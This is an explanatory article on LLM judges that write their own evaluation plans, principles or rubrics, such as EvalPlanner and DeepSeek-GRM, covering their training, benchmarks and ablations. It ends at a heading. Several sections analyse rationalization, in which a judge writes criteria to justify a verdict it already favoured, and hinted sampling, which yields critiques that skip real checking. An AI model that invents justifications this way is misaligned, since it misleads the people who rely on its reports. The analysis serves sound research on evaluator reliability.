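# Judges that write their own evaluation plans, principles or rubrics

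## What it means for a judge to write its own criteria

A judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the best of several answers. During training, the judge's score can serve as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. After training, developers use judges to compare finished models, and many popular leaderboards use a single fixed judge.

People can do this grading too, but their comparisons are expensive and require experts when the subject is code or mathematics. The comparisons also become outdated because, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, human labels describe the answers of older, weaker models. A program can grade some answers, such as a sum with a known result or code that comes with tests, but not an essay or a piece of advice. The standard for those changes from request to request, so somebody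 has to decide what a good answer to each one would look like.

Some judges write their own criteria before giving a verdict. These can take the form of an evaluation plan (free-form steps, which may include a reference answer or test cases), a set of principles (short statements of what a good answer needs, sometimes with weights) or a rubric (a list of separate criteria, usually yes/no questions). "Self-written criteria" covers all three. Developers claim that self-written criteria make verdicts more accurate, that sampling many sets of them improves verdicts further, and that having the criteria in writing makes a verdict easier to audit.

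### An example: the French pub

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, print a complete evaluation by their judge, EvalPlanner. The user supplies a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix, with its price range, customer rating and location, and asks only for the name and the "eatType". Answer B gives only the name and "pub", while Answer A adds the location and price range.

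The judge starts with a plan to check that the requested attributes are there, that their values match the text, and whether there is anything extra. The plan also contains a reference answer, which lists the name as The Phoenix and the type as "French pub".

The judge then executes the plan on the two answers. At step one, it notes that A has four attributes where the user wanted two. At step two, it faults both answers because neither includes the word "French". At step three, it again counts the extra attributes against A, and it chooses B.

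B is clearly the better answer. The reference answer is doubtful, though, since "pub" is a good reply to the question of what type of place this is. The mistake did no harm here because it affected both answers equally and the judge only had to choose between them. If A had written "French pub", the same plan would have given A an undeserved point. A judge giving marks out of ten would also have marked down two correct values. A reader can quickly spot the mistake by reading the plan, but not from the verdict alone.

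### Judges that output a number and judges that write

The older kind of judge writes nothing. A scalar reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number for an answer. Developers train it on preference pairs: an instruction with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to instruction $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, then the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

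$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When the gap is 2, the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labels in the data likely. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so a single answer's score has no fixed meaning.

A generative reward model writes text, and software then extracts a score or a choice from it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which writes a critique and outputs a separate number. *RubricBench* (2026) lists ArmoRM and Tulu-3-RM among the scalar models, and RM-R1 and Nemotron-GenRM among the generative ones.

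A judge has to generate text to write its own criteria, so every judge covered here is a generative model. When run with some randomness, a generative judge writes a different evaluation each time and may reach a different score, so it makes sense to run it repeatedly and combine the results. Repeated runs add nothing with a scalar model, which returns the same number every time. The drawback of a generative judge is that writing a page of reasoning takes far more computation than producing one number.

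### Scores, choices and the order of the answers

Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own number, while pairwise choice picks the better of two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise choice with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with uses where an answer's absolute quality matters, such as marking a student's work. A pairwise judge is of little use when there is only one answer, and it needs an additional procedure to rank ten.

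Systems called "pointwise" differ in whether the judge sees the other answers when it scores one. The judge of Liu and colleagues reads all the candidate answers together and then gives each a score from 1 to 10. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a judge that scores each answer in isolation. That judge can still learn from preference pairs, because its training rewards it for scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one.

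Showing a judge the answers together creates position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65.0% of cases when the experimenters swapped the answers. Showing it a few worked examples raised this to 77.5%. The paper proposes asking the judge twice, once in each order, and calling it a tie if the verdicts differ.

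Position-consistent accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy because it counts only the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that flips a coin has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a position-consistent accuracy of 25%. One that always picks the first answer gets 50% and 0%. So one judge's ordinary accuracy can't be fairly compared with another's position-consistent accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings, Wang and colleagues measured an untrained Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 65.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.5% position-consistent accuracy.

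Rubrics don't eliminate order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six judges one text at a time with a five-point rubric, and rotated the order of its five options. An unbiased judge would pick each slot 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last slot 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the slots almost evenly. Where several answers competed, reordering the rubric options changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also shifted the scores. The judges didn't write these rubrics, but there is no obvious reason a judge's own rubric would avoid these effects.

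### Three ways to train a judge

Very few developers have a set of expert-written evaluations to train on. They have preference pairs instead, which contain the right verdict but not the reasoning behind it. Most training therefore rewards the judge for the right final verdict and ignores the text before it. All three methods below can use this approach, called outcome-only training.

**Fine-tuning on filtered samples** is the simplest method. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 evaluations from the current model, discarded those with the wrong verdict, and trained the model to reproduce one of the rest, chosen at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. To make pairs without human preference labels, they had a model answer an instruction, then write a good answer to a slightly altered instruction, which they treated as the rejected answer to the original.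 Five rounds raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of judges.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** also makes use of the failures. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for training models on preferred and dispreferred answers, but the "answers" can just as well be evaluations. Here $x$ is the judge's whole input, $y_w$ an evaluation that ended in the right verdict, and $y_l$ one that ended in the wrong verdict. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much likelier an evaluation $y$ has become since training began. The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is

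$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

At the start both ratios equal 1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the good evaluation gains probability relative to the bad one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the DPO paper's experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate. EvalPlanner learned its plans through DPO.

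**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, each output gets a reward $r_i$, and the method compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $d$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. Suppose a judge writes eight evaluations of one pair, earning 1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If six are right, each of those gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each of the two wrong ones gets about −1.73, so a wrong evaluation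 affects training more than a right one. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods because its training signal is entirely relative. Liu and colleagues used GRPO in self-principled critique tuning, their method for teaching a judge to write principles.

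DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of samples, while GRPO keeps drawing new ones from the model as it changes. This difference seems to matter, because in *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments on mathematics problems, filtered fine-tuning worked clearly better with fresh samples than with old ones, and the gap opened late in training.

With an outcome-only reward, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an output, including both the criteria and the verdict. Filtering and DPO also accept or reject whole evaluations. All three methods would count the French pub evaluation as a complete success, including its dubious reference answer. The reward also doesn't prevent rationalization, in which the model reaches a verdict for other reasons and writes criteria to fit it.

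### How the criteria moved from people to models

People wrote the first criteria. Liu and colleagues trace the use of principles for language models to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which hand-written rules guided models in producing safe training data. The 2023 MT-Bench paper put its criteria into a fixed judging prompt, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail for every request. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but this doesn't work very well. Wang and colleagues used the prompt, and their finished judge still scored 85.5 on RewardBench when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second.

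*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had the model write part of the criteria. People defined the quality to be judged, such as the coherence of a summary, and GPT-4 turned the definition into a numbered list of evaluation steps. The judge then applied the same list to every summary. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings, averaged across four qualities, was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Most of that small gain came from fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455.

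Wang and colleagues' Self-Taught Evaluator (2024) went further, though almost incidentally. It used the fixed prompt, but in the paper's sample evaluation the judge wrote its own criteria for the case. The user had asked for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers correctly gave 35%. The judge, which could see both answers, listed accuracy, relevance, clarity, formula application and "contextual understanding". It gave both answers full marks on the first four. On the fifth it gave A four points and B three, because B had labelled its working "percentage calculation" where A had written "percentage difference", so A won by one point. The text doesn't show whether the fifth criterion led to the preference for A or resulted from it.

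### Where the designs differ

Developers began training judges to write their own criteria in 2025, with EvalPlanner and the judge of Liu and colleagues. Later designs differ in four ways.

Judges that write their own criteria differ in the form those criteria take. A free-form plan can include anything the judge finds useful, such as a worked solution or a set of test inputs. A rubric is more rigid, but the judge gives a separate verdict on each item, so a person can check each verdict and a program can add them up. Principles fall somewhere between the two, and the judge has to interpret them.

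The risk of rationalization probably depends more on when the judge writes its criteria. If it writes them before seeing the answers, it can't tailor them to a favourite, but it may miss what separates the two answers. If it writes them afterwards, it can address the actual differences, but it can also invent a reason to prefer its favourite. Liu and colleagues' judge sees the answers when it writes its principles. EvalPlanner is harder to classify because the prompt that produced its initial training plans contained only the instruction, while the finished judge receives the instruction and both answers in a single prompt. Its plans are independent of the answers only to the extent that training taught it to plan without using them.

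These methods also differ in how many models they use. EvalPlanner uses one model, which writes the plan and carries it out in one continuous text. *RUBRIC-ARROW* trains a rubric writer and a separate judge in turn, freezing one while training the other. The judge scores both answers under the same rubric.

Some developers train the model that writes the criteria, and others only prompt it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B without further training, and one strategy it compares has the model write a rubric from the user's prompt alone. Prompting takes little work, while training a rubric writer often requires preference labels. Building its training rubrics can also require reference answers, a dependence that *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) counts as a weakness of earlier work.

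### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in research on these judges. The basic measure in each is how often the judge picks the answer that the benchmark counts as better.

- **RewardBench** tests whether a judge prefers the chosen answer in pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- **RM-Bench** tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists being swayed by style.
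- **JudgeBench** tests judges on difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with answers written by strong models.
- **PPE** tests how well a judge's preferences predict the quality of a model trained on them, with one part on human preferences and another on tasks with checkable answers.

Saha and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. On RewardBench they follow the original protocol, which shows each pair in a single order, so EvalPlanner's RewardBench score comes from an easier test.

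## Evaluation plans and how EvalPlanner learns them

EvalPlanner, the judge in the French pub example, splits each evaluation into a plan, an execution of the plan and a verdict. Saha and colleagues built it at Meta to address two faults they saw in earlier judges. Developers had decided in advance what those judges' reasoning should contain, such as a list of criteria or a set of verification questions, although an essay and a mathematics problem need different treatment. The judges also worked out how to grade while they were grading. EvalPlanner writes its own plan for each evaluation before it starts grading.

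### The verdict as a formula

Let $x$ be the user's instruction, $a$ and $b$ the two answers, $z$ the plan, $e$ its execution and $v$ the verdict. Saha and colleagues write the probability of a verdict as

$$p(v \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(v \mid e,z,x,a,b)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(z \mid x).$$

From right to left, the factors correspond to the judge's steps of writing a plan, executing it on the two answers, and drawing a verdict from the execution. The sums run over every plan and every execution the judge could write. There are too many to add up, so the trained judge writes one plan and one execution, choosing the most likely token at each step.

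The last factor is $p(z \mid x)$, where the chain rule would give $p(z \mid x,a,b)$. Leaving out $a$ and $b$ assumes that the plan depends only on the instruction. This holds for the plans at the start of training, because the model writes them without seeing the answers, but it may not hold for the finished judge's plans.

### From answer pairs to a trained judge

EvalPlanner needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Saha and colleagues obtained these without having people compare answers. They used 17,588 pairs from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 4,141 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The WildChat pairs are those of the Self-Taught Evaluator, in which the rejected answer responds to a slightly altered instruction. For MATH, a Mixtral model attempted each problem several times, and its solutions were labeled chosen or rejected according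 to whether the final answer was right.

A seed model, either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then writes the first evaluations in two steps. The planning prompt takes only the user's instruction as input, and the model writes five evaluation plans for each instruction. A plan can include a step-by-step reference answer where appropriate.

The execution prompt contains the instruction, both answers and one of the plans, along with directions to follow the plan step by step, add nothing to it and finish with a verdict. The model executes each plan eight times, four with answer $a$ first and four with answer $b$ first. It samples at a temperature of 0.8, which gives enough randomness to make the texts differ.

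A plan, one execution and its verdict together form a trace. A trace counts as correct if the verdict matches the known winner, and nobody checks the plan or the reasoning. Training then has three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions, half from each source, with one randomly chosen correct trace for each.
2. A first round of DPO on the same 5,000 instructions, with pairs of correct and incorrect traces.
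3. A second round of DPO on the remaining 17,000 or so instructions, with new traces from the model that came out of the first round.

By the third stage, training had already used 2,500 of the 4,141 MATH problems, so about nine tenths of the second round's data comes from WildChat. Each stage runs for at most 1,000 steps, and Saha and colleagues keep the checkpoint that does best on a small validation set.

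In all three stages, the model learns to produce the whole trace from one prompt, the fixed judging prompt from MT-Bench. That prompt doesn't mention a plan and tells the judge to begin by comparing the two answers. The trained judge writes a plan anyway, because every training trace began with one.

### One instruction, 40 traces

Five plans with eight executions each make 40 traces for one instruction. Each combination of a plan and an order has four executions, so the traces fall into ten groups of four. According to Saha and colleagues' formulas for their DPO data, each correct trace forms a pair with each incorrect trace in the same group. A group with three correct traces and one incorrect trace yields three training pairs, an even split yields four, and a group whose traces are all correct or all incorrect yields none.

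Suppose the verdicts for one instruction come out like this:

| Plan | Right verdicts, $a$ first | Right verdicts, $b$ first | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Here 23 of the 40 traces are correct, and they produce 17 training pairs. Plan 1 always works, while Plan 5 never does, perhaps because it contains a wrong reference answer. This contrast would be especially useful to learn, but all 17 pairs come from plans with mixed results, so neither plan appears in any of them.

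### Why the plan drops out of the DPO loss

In every one of those pairs, the good trace and the bad trace also share the same plan, and this has a consequence for what DPO can teach. As before, $\rho$ measures how much likelier a text has become since training began, here with $x$, $a$ and $b$ in the prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this to give each token of a rejected answer its own weight in DPO. It also lets us separate a trace into the plan and everything after it:

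$$\log \rho(z,e,v) = \log \rho(z) + \log \rho(e,v \mid z).$$

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the good trace, with execution $e_w$ and verdict $v_w$, and the bad trace, with $e_l$ and $v_l$. When both have the plan $z$, that difference is

$$\big[\log \rho(z) + \log \rho(e_w,v_w \mid z)\big] - \big[\log \rho(z) + \log \rho(e_l,v_l \mid z)\big] = \log \rho(e_w,v_w \mid z) - \log \rho(e_l,v_l \mid z).$$

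The term for the plan cancels, so the DPO loss doesn't depend on the plan's probability and doesn't directly train the model to raise or lower it. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured output, describes the general case, in which two outputs begin with the same tokens and their gradient terms cancel up to the first token that differs. In that setting the cancellation is a defect, because if a model is uncertain about the shared tokens, training doesn't directly improve its predictions of them.

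Saha and colleagues nevertheless write that their pairs enable the model "to learn to generate better plans in the first place". They also describe the good and bad traces as varying in both plan and execution, but the traces in the printed pairs don't vary in both. The July 2025 revision still has both the formulas and the claim. Their abstract for the ICML 2025 proceedings also describes a method that optimizes over plans and executions.

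Perhaps the formulas are a simplification, and the actual code also pairs traces with different plans. In the example above, pairing every correct trace with every incorrect one in the same order would give 99 pairs with $a$ first and 96 with $b$ first. Of these 195 pairs, 178 would combine two different plans, so their plan terms wouldn't cancel, and DPO would make plan 1 more likely at the expense of plan 5. The paper's sentence about constructing pairs "for all plans" could mean this. But the formulas explicitly pair only traces that share a plan, so anyone who rebuilt EvalPlanner from them would get only the other 17 pairs.

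Fine-tuning can still improve the plans, because it uses one randomly chosen correct trace for each instruction, and plans that work better supply more of those traces. In the example, plan 1 supplies 8 of the 23 correct traces, so it has about a 35% chance of being chosen, while plan 5 supplies none. The signal is weak with only one trace per instruction, and it stops after the first stage. DPO may also change the plans, since the same weights produce plans and executions, but nothing in the printed loss favours better plans. If the formulas are accurate, DPO mainly teaches EvalPlanner to execute a given plan well.

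### Does the judge plan without using the answers?

Saha and colleagues deliberately left the answers out of the planning prompt so that a plan would describe how to evaluate them without starting the evaluation. But the finished judge has both answers in its prompt, so its plan could still be a rationalization for preferring one of them.

Fine-tuning pulls in two directions here. The plans in the fine-tuning data come from a model that didn't have the answers, so imitating them should teach the judge to plan as if it didn't have them either. But the filter for correct verdicts lets the answers back in. The chance that a given plan ends up in the fine-tuning data is roughly

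$$q(z \mid x,a,b) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\; c(z,x,a,b),$$

where $c$ is the chance that executing plan $z$ on these two answers produces the right verdict. This second factor depends on the answers.

In the French pub example, a plan that checks for unrequested attributes leads to B, the better answer. A plan that rewards completeness might lead to A, and the filter would then discard its traces. Because the model has both answers in its prompt during fine-tuning, it can learn to write checks that favour the better one. This is useful when the judge initially favours the better answer, because the plan then focuses on the relevant difference, but when the judge initially favours the worse one, the plan makes the mistake look well reasoned.

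The second round of DPO weakens the separation further, because the model no longer writes its plans from the instruction alone. It writes complete traces with both answers in its prompt. Saha and colleagues then extract the plans from these traces and sample new executions for each plan.

An easy way to test whether the plan depends on the answers is to keep the instruction fixed, change the two answers, and see whether the plan changes. The judge runs without randomness, so if it ignored the answers while planning, the plan would stay the same word for word. Saha and colleagues don't report this test, and their printed examples can't replace it. The third step of the French pub plan checks for exactly the fault that decides the case, but a planner with no access to the answers could easily have written the same step, because the user had asked for only two attributes.

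### What the plans contain

The printed plans differ a great deal from task to task. One is for a request to write a Python function that splits a string into its separate groups of nested brackets. Its first step is to check the function's name, parameters and return type. The next steps are to run the user's example, add five more inputs with their expected outputs, test how the function handles invalid input, assess readability, and check some edge cases.

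The expected outputs for the five added inputs are right. However, four of the plan's ten tests use unbalanced strings, such as a single opening bracket, and the plan lists an error as the correct result for each. The user had said that the groups are balanced and hadn't asked for any error, so a good function could fail all four tests because it lacks unnecessary checks.

The doubtful reference answer in the French pub case hurt both answers equally, but this mistake wouldn't, because one programmer may add input checks where another doesn't. The judge also can't run code, so for every test it has to work out in text what the function would return, and it can get that wrong even when the test is correct.

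Unlike the previous plan, the plan for a geometry problem begins by solving it. A triangle is inscribed in a circle, with a diameter as one side. One angle is 14°, and the user asks for another. In the plan, the judge lists the known facts, recalls that the angle opposite a diameter is 90°, and uses the sum of the angles in a triangle to get 76°. To execute such a plan, the judge mostly compares each answer with its own solution.

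This works well if the judge can solve the problem. If it can't, its wrong solution may agree with one of the two answers, and that answer will probably win. General criteria such as "accuracy" and "clarity" carry less of this risk, but they give the judge much less help in finding the error in a long calculation.

### Benchmark results

Saha and colleagues trained one judge from each of the two Llama models. The table compares each judge with its seed model and with Skywork-Critic, a 70B judge trained on 80,000 preference pairs rather than EvalPlanner's 22,000.

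| Benchmark | Scoring | Llama-3.1 seed → EvalPlanner | Llama-3.3 seed → EvalPlanner | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | one order | 84.0 → 93.9 | 85.4 → 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | one order | 64.9 → 80.0 | 69.5 → 82.1 | 74.1 |
| PPE | one order | – → 66.9 | 65.8 → 67.9 | – |
| FollowBenchEval | both orders | 44.4 → 56.6 | 52.2 → 65.4 | 52.2 |
| JudgeBench | both orders | 50.3 → 50.9 | 48.6 → 56.6 | 57.1 |

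According to the July 2025 revision of the paper, the RM-Bench scores come from a single random order of the responses, as on RewardBench and PPE. An earlier version wrongly described them as position-consistent.

EvalPlanner scores much higher on RewardBench than its seed model does. With the Llama-3.1 seed, the score barely changed on ordinary chat, from 97.2 to 97.5, but rose from 70.2 to 89.4 on the harder chat questions. EvalPlanner leads the next-best judge, LMUnit, by only 0.5 points overall, and with about 3,000 pairs in the benchmark, chance alone gives each score an uncertainty of nearly half a point. Its more interesting result is reaching this score with so few training pairs and no human preference labels.

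EvalPlanner's clearest improvement is on RM-Bench. The benchmark's hard subset tests whether a detailed, well-formatted answer can mislead the judge. The Llama-3.3 seed scores 64.8 there, while EvalPlanner scores 84.3, which is higher than it scores on the easy subset. A judge that first works out what the user asked for may be less likely to favor headings and extra length, though the training pairs could have had the same effect without any plan.

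Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval themselves from prompts with one to five explicit constraints, such as a word limit. One small model writes both answers to a prompt, so they have a similar style, but only one answer meets all the constraints. This ought to suit a planning judge, since the plan can list the constraints and the execution can check them one by one. EvalPlanner beats Skywork-Critic by 13 points on this benchmark. With only 205 pairs, the size of that lead is uncertain, but it is probably too big to be luck.

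Results on PPE are more mixed. With the Llama-3.3 seed, accuracy on tasks with checkable answers rose from 65.7 to 70.2, but accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, from 65.9 to 65.6. The training pairs may explain the difference, because the rejected answer in every pair either responds to a different instruction or has a wrong final result. Such pairs can teach a judge to notice failures, but they contain little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

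EvalPlanner's weakest results are on JudgeBench. The judge built on Llama-3.1 gained only 0.6 points overall, because its reasoning score rose from 36.7 to 50.0 but its knowledge score fell from 53.9 to 48.1. The judge built on Llama-3.3 gained 8 points but finished slightly behind Skywork-Critic. Its coding score fell from 45.2 to 42.9, which is consistent with one more wrong answer among 42 pairs. There is no sign that writing test cases into the plan made it better at judging difficult code.

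Saha and colleagues also trained an 8B version, whose RewardBench score rose from 69.5 to 83.0, nearly matching the untrained 70B model's. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this 8B judge on more benchmarks. It was much better than its seed model on RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval, but slightly worse on JudgeBench and both halves of PPE.

In their results for swapped answers on PPE's checkable tasks, the share of pairs where the verdict changed with the order fell from 44.1% to 25.7% after training. The share that the judge got right in both orders (position-consistent accuracy) rose from 30.2% to 37.3%. That rise accounts for only 7 of the 18 points, so the judge must have settled on the wrong answer for most of the pairs that stopped flipping. Training made the judge more consistent but no better at telling which answer was right, which shows that position-consistent accuracy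 can rise through consistency alone.

### Which part of the method helps?

Saha and colleagues ran most of their ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method, on RewardBench with a smaller version of the judge. They trained this version from Llama-3.1 on 2,500 MATH problems and no chat data. The seed model scores 84.0, and a judge trained to output only the verdict scores 86.2. Fine-tuning on full traces raises the seed model's score to 86.8, and adding DPO raises it to 90.5.

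Most of the gain comes at the DPO stage. Before that, a judge that writes a plan and an execution is only 0.6 points ahead of one that writes neither, a gap that could easily be chance. This fits a reading of the formulas in which only fine-tuning selects among plans. If that reading is right, selecting plans contributed little, and the improvement came from better executions.

An experiment that varied the number of sampled traces weakly supports the same conclusion. Three plans with four executions each scored 88.8, five plans with four executions each scored 89.3, and five plans with eight executions each scored 90.5. If the executions are split evenly between the two orders, going from four to eight per plan raises the maximum number of pairs per instruction from 10 to 40, and all the extra pairs contrast executions of the same plan.

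Free-form plans did better than more restricted ones. When the planning prompt asked for a list of criteria, the judge scored 83.9, no better than the untrained seed model. It scored 84.8 with verification questions and 86.8 with free-form plans. The 86.8 matches the score for fine-tuning alone, so Saha and colleagues probably made the comparison before DPO, and the ranking could change afterwards.

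The free-form prompt may also have done better because it was the only one that suggested writing a reference answer, rather than because it left the plan unconstrained. All the training problems in this experiment were mathematical, and a worked solution is about the most useful thing a plan for a mathematics problem can contain. A prompt that asked for criteria plus a reference answer might have done just as well.

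The choice of training problems mattered less than one might expect. The judge trained only on MATH scored 90.1 on safety, compared with 82.8 for the seed model, and 79.8 on harder chat, compared with 70.2. Training on 2,500 WildChat instructions instead raised these scores to 91.7 and 82.9, but the reasoning score was 89.3, compared with 93.4 for the MATH-trained judge. The mathematics problems may have taught the judge to check an answer step by step and base its verdict on the result, since they can't have taught it what a safe answer looks like.

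With the full data, two rounds of DPO were better than one. A single round scored 92.3 on 5,000 pairs and 92.5 on all 22,000, so the extra data alone added almost nothing. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs into two rounds gave 93.9. Saha and colleagues attribute the gain to fresh traces from the improved model, which agrees with *DeepSeekMath*'s finding on fresh samples. But the second round also adds plans the model wrote with the answers in its prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

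None of these comparisons isolates the effect of planning, which would require a judge that reasons without a plan but goes through the same rounds of DPO on the same answer pairs. The 4.3-point gap between 86.2 and 90.5 combines the effects of reasoning, planning and DPO. The closest comparison is by Whitehouse and colleagues, who trained 8B judges with GRPO on EvalPlanner's data and found little difference between prompting for a plan and prompting only for reasoning.

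## Principles and how self-principled critique tuning works

EvalPlanner's plans can contain anything from a test case to a worked solution. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes something narrower, a list of weighted principles. It learns to do this through self-principled critique tuning. Before training anything, the team checked whether principles help a judge.

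### A test with filtered principles

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Chat Hard, the harder chat questions in RewardBench. It scored 76.1 with no principles and 75.9 with principles it wrote itself. They then had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times for each pair, and kept only the principles that had led to the right answer. With those, it scored 77.8. They concluded that proper principles improve a judge's scores, even if the ones a model first writes don't.

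This result is hard to interpret because the filter uses the correct label of the same pair that GPT-4o then judges. In the French pub example, the filter would usually keep a list headed by "gives only what the user asked for", which tends to lead to B, and drop one headed by "completeness", which tends to lead to A. The surviving list therefore hints at which answer is labelled better, a hint that a judge in normal use doesn't get because nobody knows the label yet.

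Even with this help, the gain was small. On Chat Hard's 456 pairs, 1.7 points is about eight pairs, which could be chance. If principles determined the verdict, the gain should have been larger, because GPT-4o would have been right on every pair where at least one of its four attempts had been right, and that should happen noticeably more often than a single attempt being right. Either the four attempts nearly always agreed, or GPT-4o reached most of its verdicts without relying much on the principles in its prompt.

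### Principles and critique in one pass

DeepSeek-GRM writes only some of its criteria itself. Its prompt contains four general ones: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge adds weighted criteria specific to the query, then analyses the answers and scores each one. In the French pub example, the fixed criterion "level of detail" would favour A, the worse answer, and the judge would have to outweigh it with a principle of its own.

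Let $P$ be the list of principles and $C$ the critique, which ends in the scores. The judge writes both in one continuous text, with probability

$$p_\theta(P, C \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n) = p_\theta(P \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n)\; p_\theta(C \mid P, x, y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

The first factor contains the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, while the corresponding factor in EvalPlanner's formula contains only the instruction. Liu and colleagues deliberately let the principles depend on the answers. They treat writing principles as part of the scoring, so that the judge can adapt the principles to the answers.

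This flexibility lets a judge write principles that support whichever answer it favours. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. One answer gives a method in three lines, and the other gives the same method with a page of advice about delicate fabrics. A judge that favours the short answer can write "gets to the point, 40%", and one that favours the long answer can write "covers different fabrics, 40%". Both principles are reasonable for this query, and either one nearly decides the verdict.

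The judge doesn't have to follow its own weights either. Suppose it writes three principles weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, and its comments on an answer would justify marks of 8, 6 and 5. The weighted average is 6.8, but the judge can still write 5 or 9, because the prompt asks only for an overall score and training doesn't check that score against the weights.

*CARE-RL* (2026) describes a judge that writes its evaluation standard from the prompt alone. The first factor in its formula for a complete evaluation is $P(\pi, \mathcal{S}_\pi \mid p)$, where $p$ is the user's prompt and $(\pi, \mathcal{S}_\pi)$ is the standard. The answer appears only in the second factor, which covers scoring. In use, the judge writes the standard once, stores it, and applies it to every candidate answer.

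### The cold start and hinted sampling

The main version of DeepSeek-GRM starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. In the first training stage, called a "cold start", the model learns to imitate sampled evaluations, which prepares it for the later reinforcement learning. To collect these evaluations, Liu and colleagues had an existing model judge each query and its answers three times. They rejected every evaluation that failed to give the best answer the highest score. They also rejected any item for which all three evaluations were right, because it was too easy.

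If the model judges an item correctly with probability $p$, an average of $3p - 3p^3$ evaluations survive both filters. That is about 0.5 evaluations for an item it gets right 90% of the time and about 1.1 for one it gets right half the time, so the filters favour items of medium difficulty. An item the model always gets wrong contributes no evaluations, however useful it might be.

The team's remedy was hinted sampling. They told the model which answer was best, asked it for one evaluation per item, and rejected the evaluation only if its scores were still wrong. This produced evaluations for items that the model couldn't judge unaided, but some of the hinted critiques took a shortcut and skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

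Hinted sampling directly encourages rationalization because the model is given the verdict before it writes any principles. A model told that the second solution is correct can call it correct without checking the calculation. Fine-tuning then trains the judge to write the same kind of text without the hint, when its confidence in the verdict may be misplaced.

The first stage used about 186,000 sampled evaluations, mixed with 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

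### The reward rule

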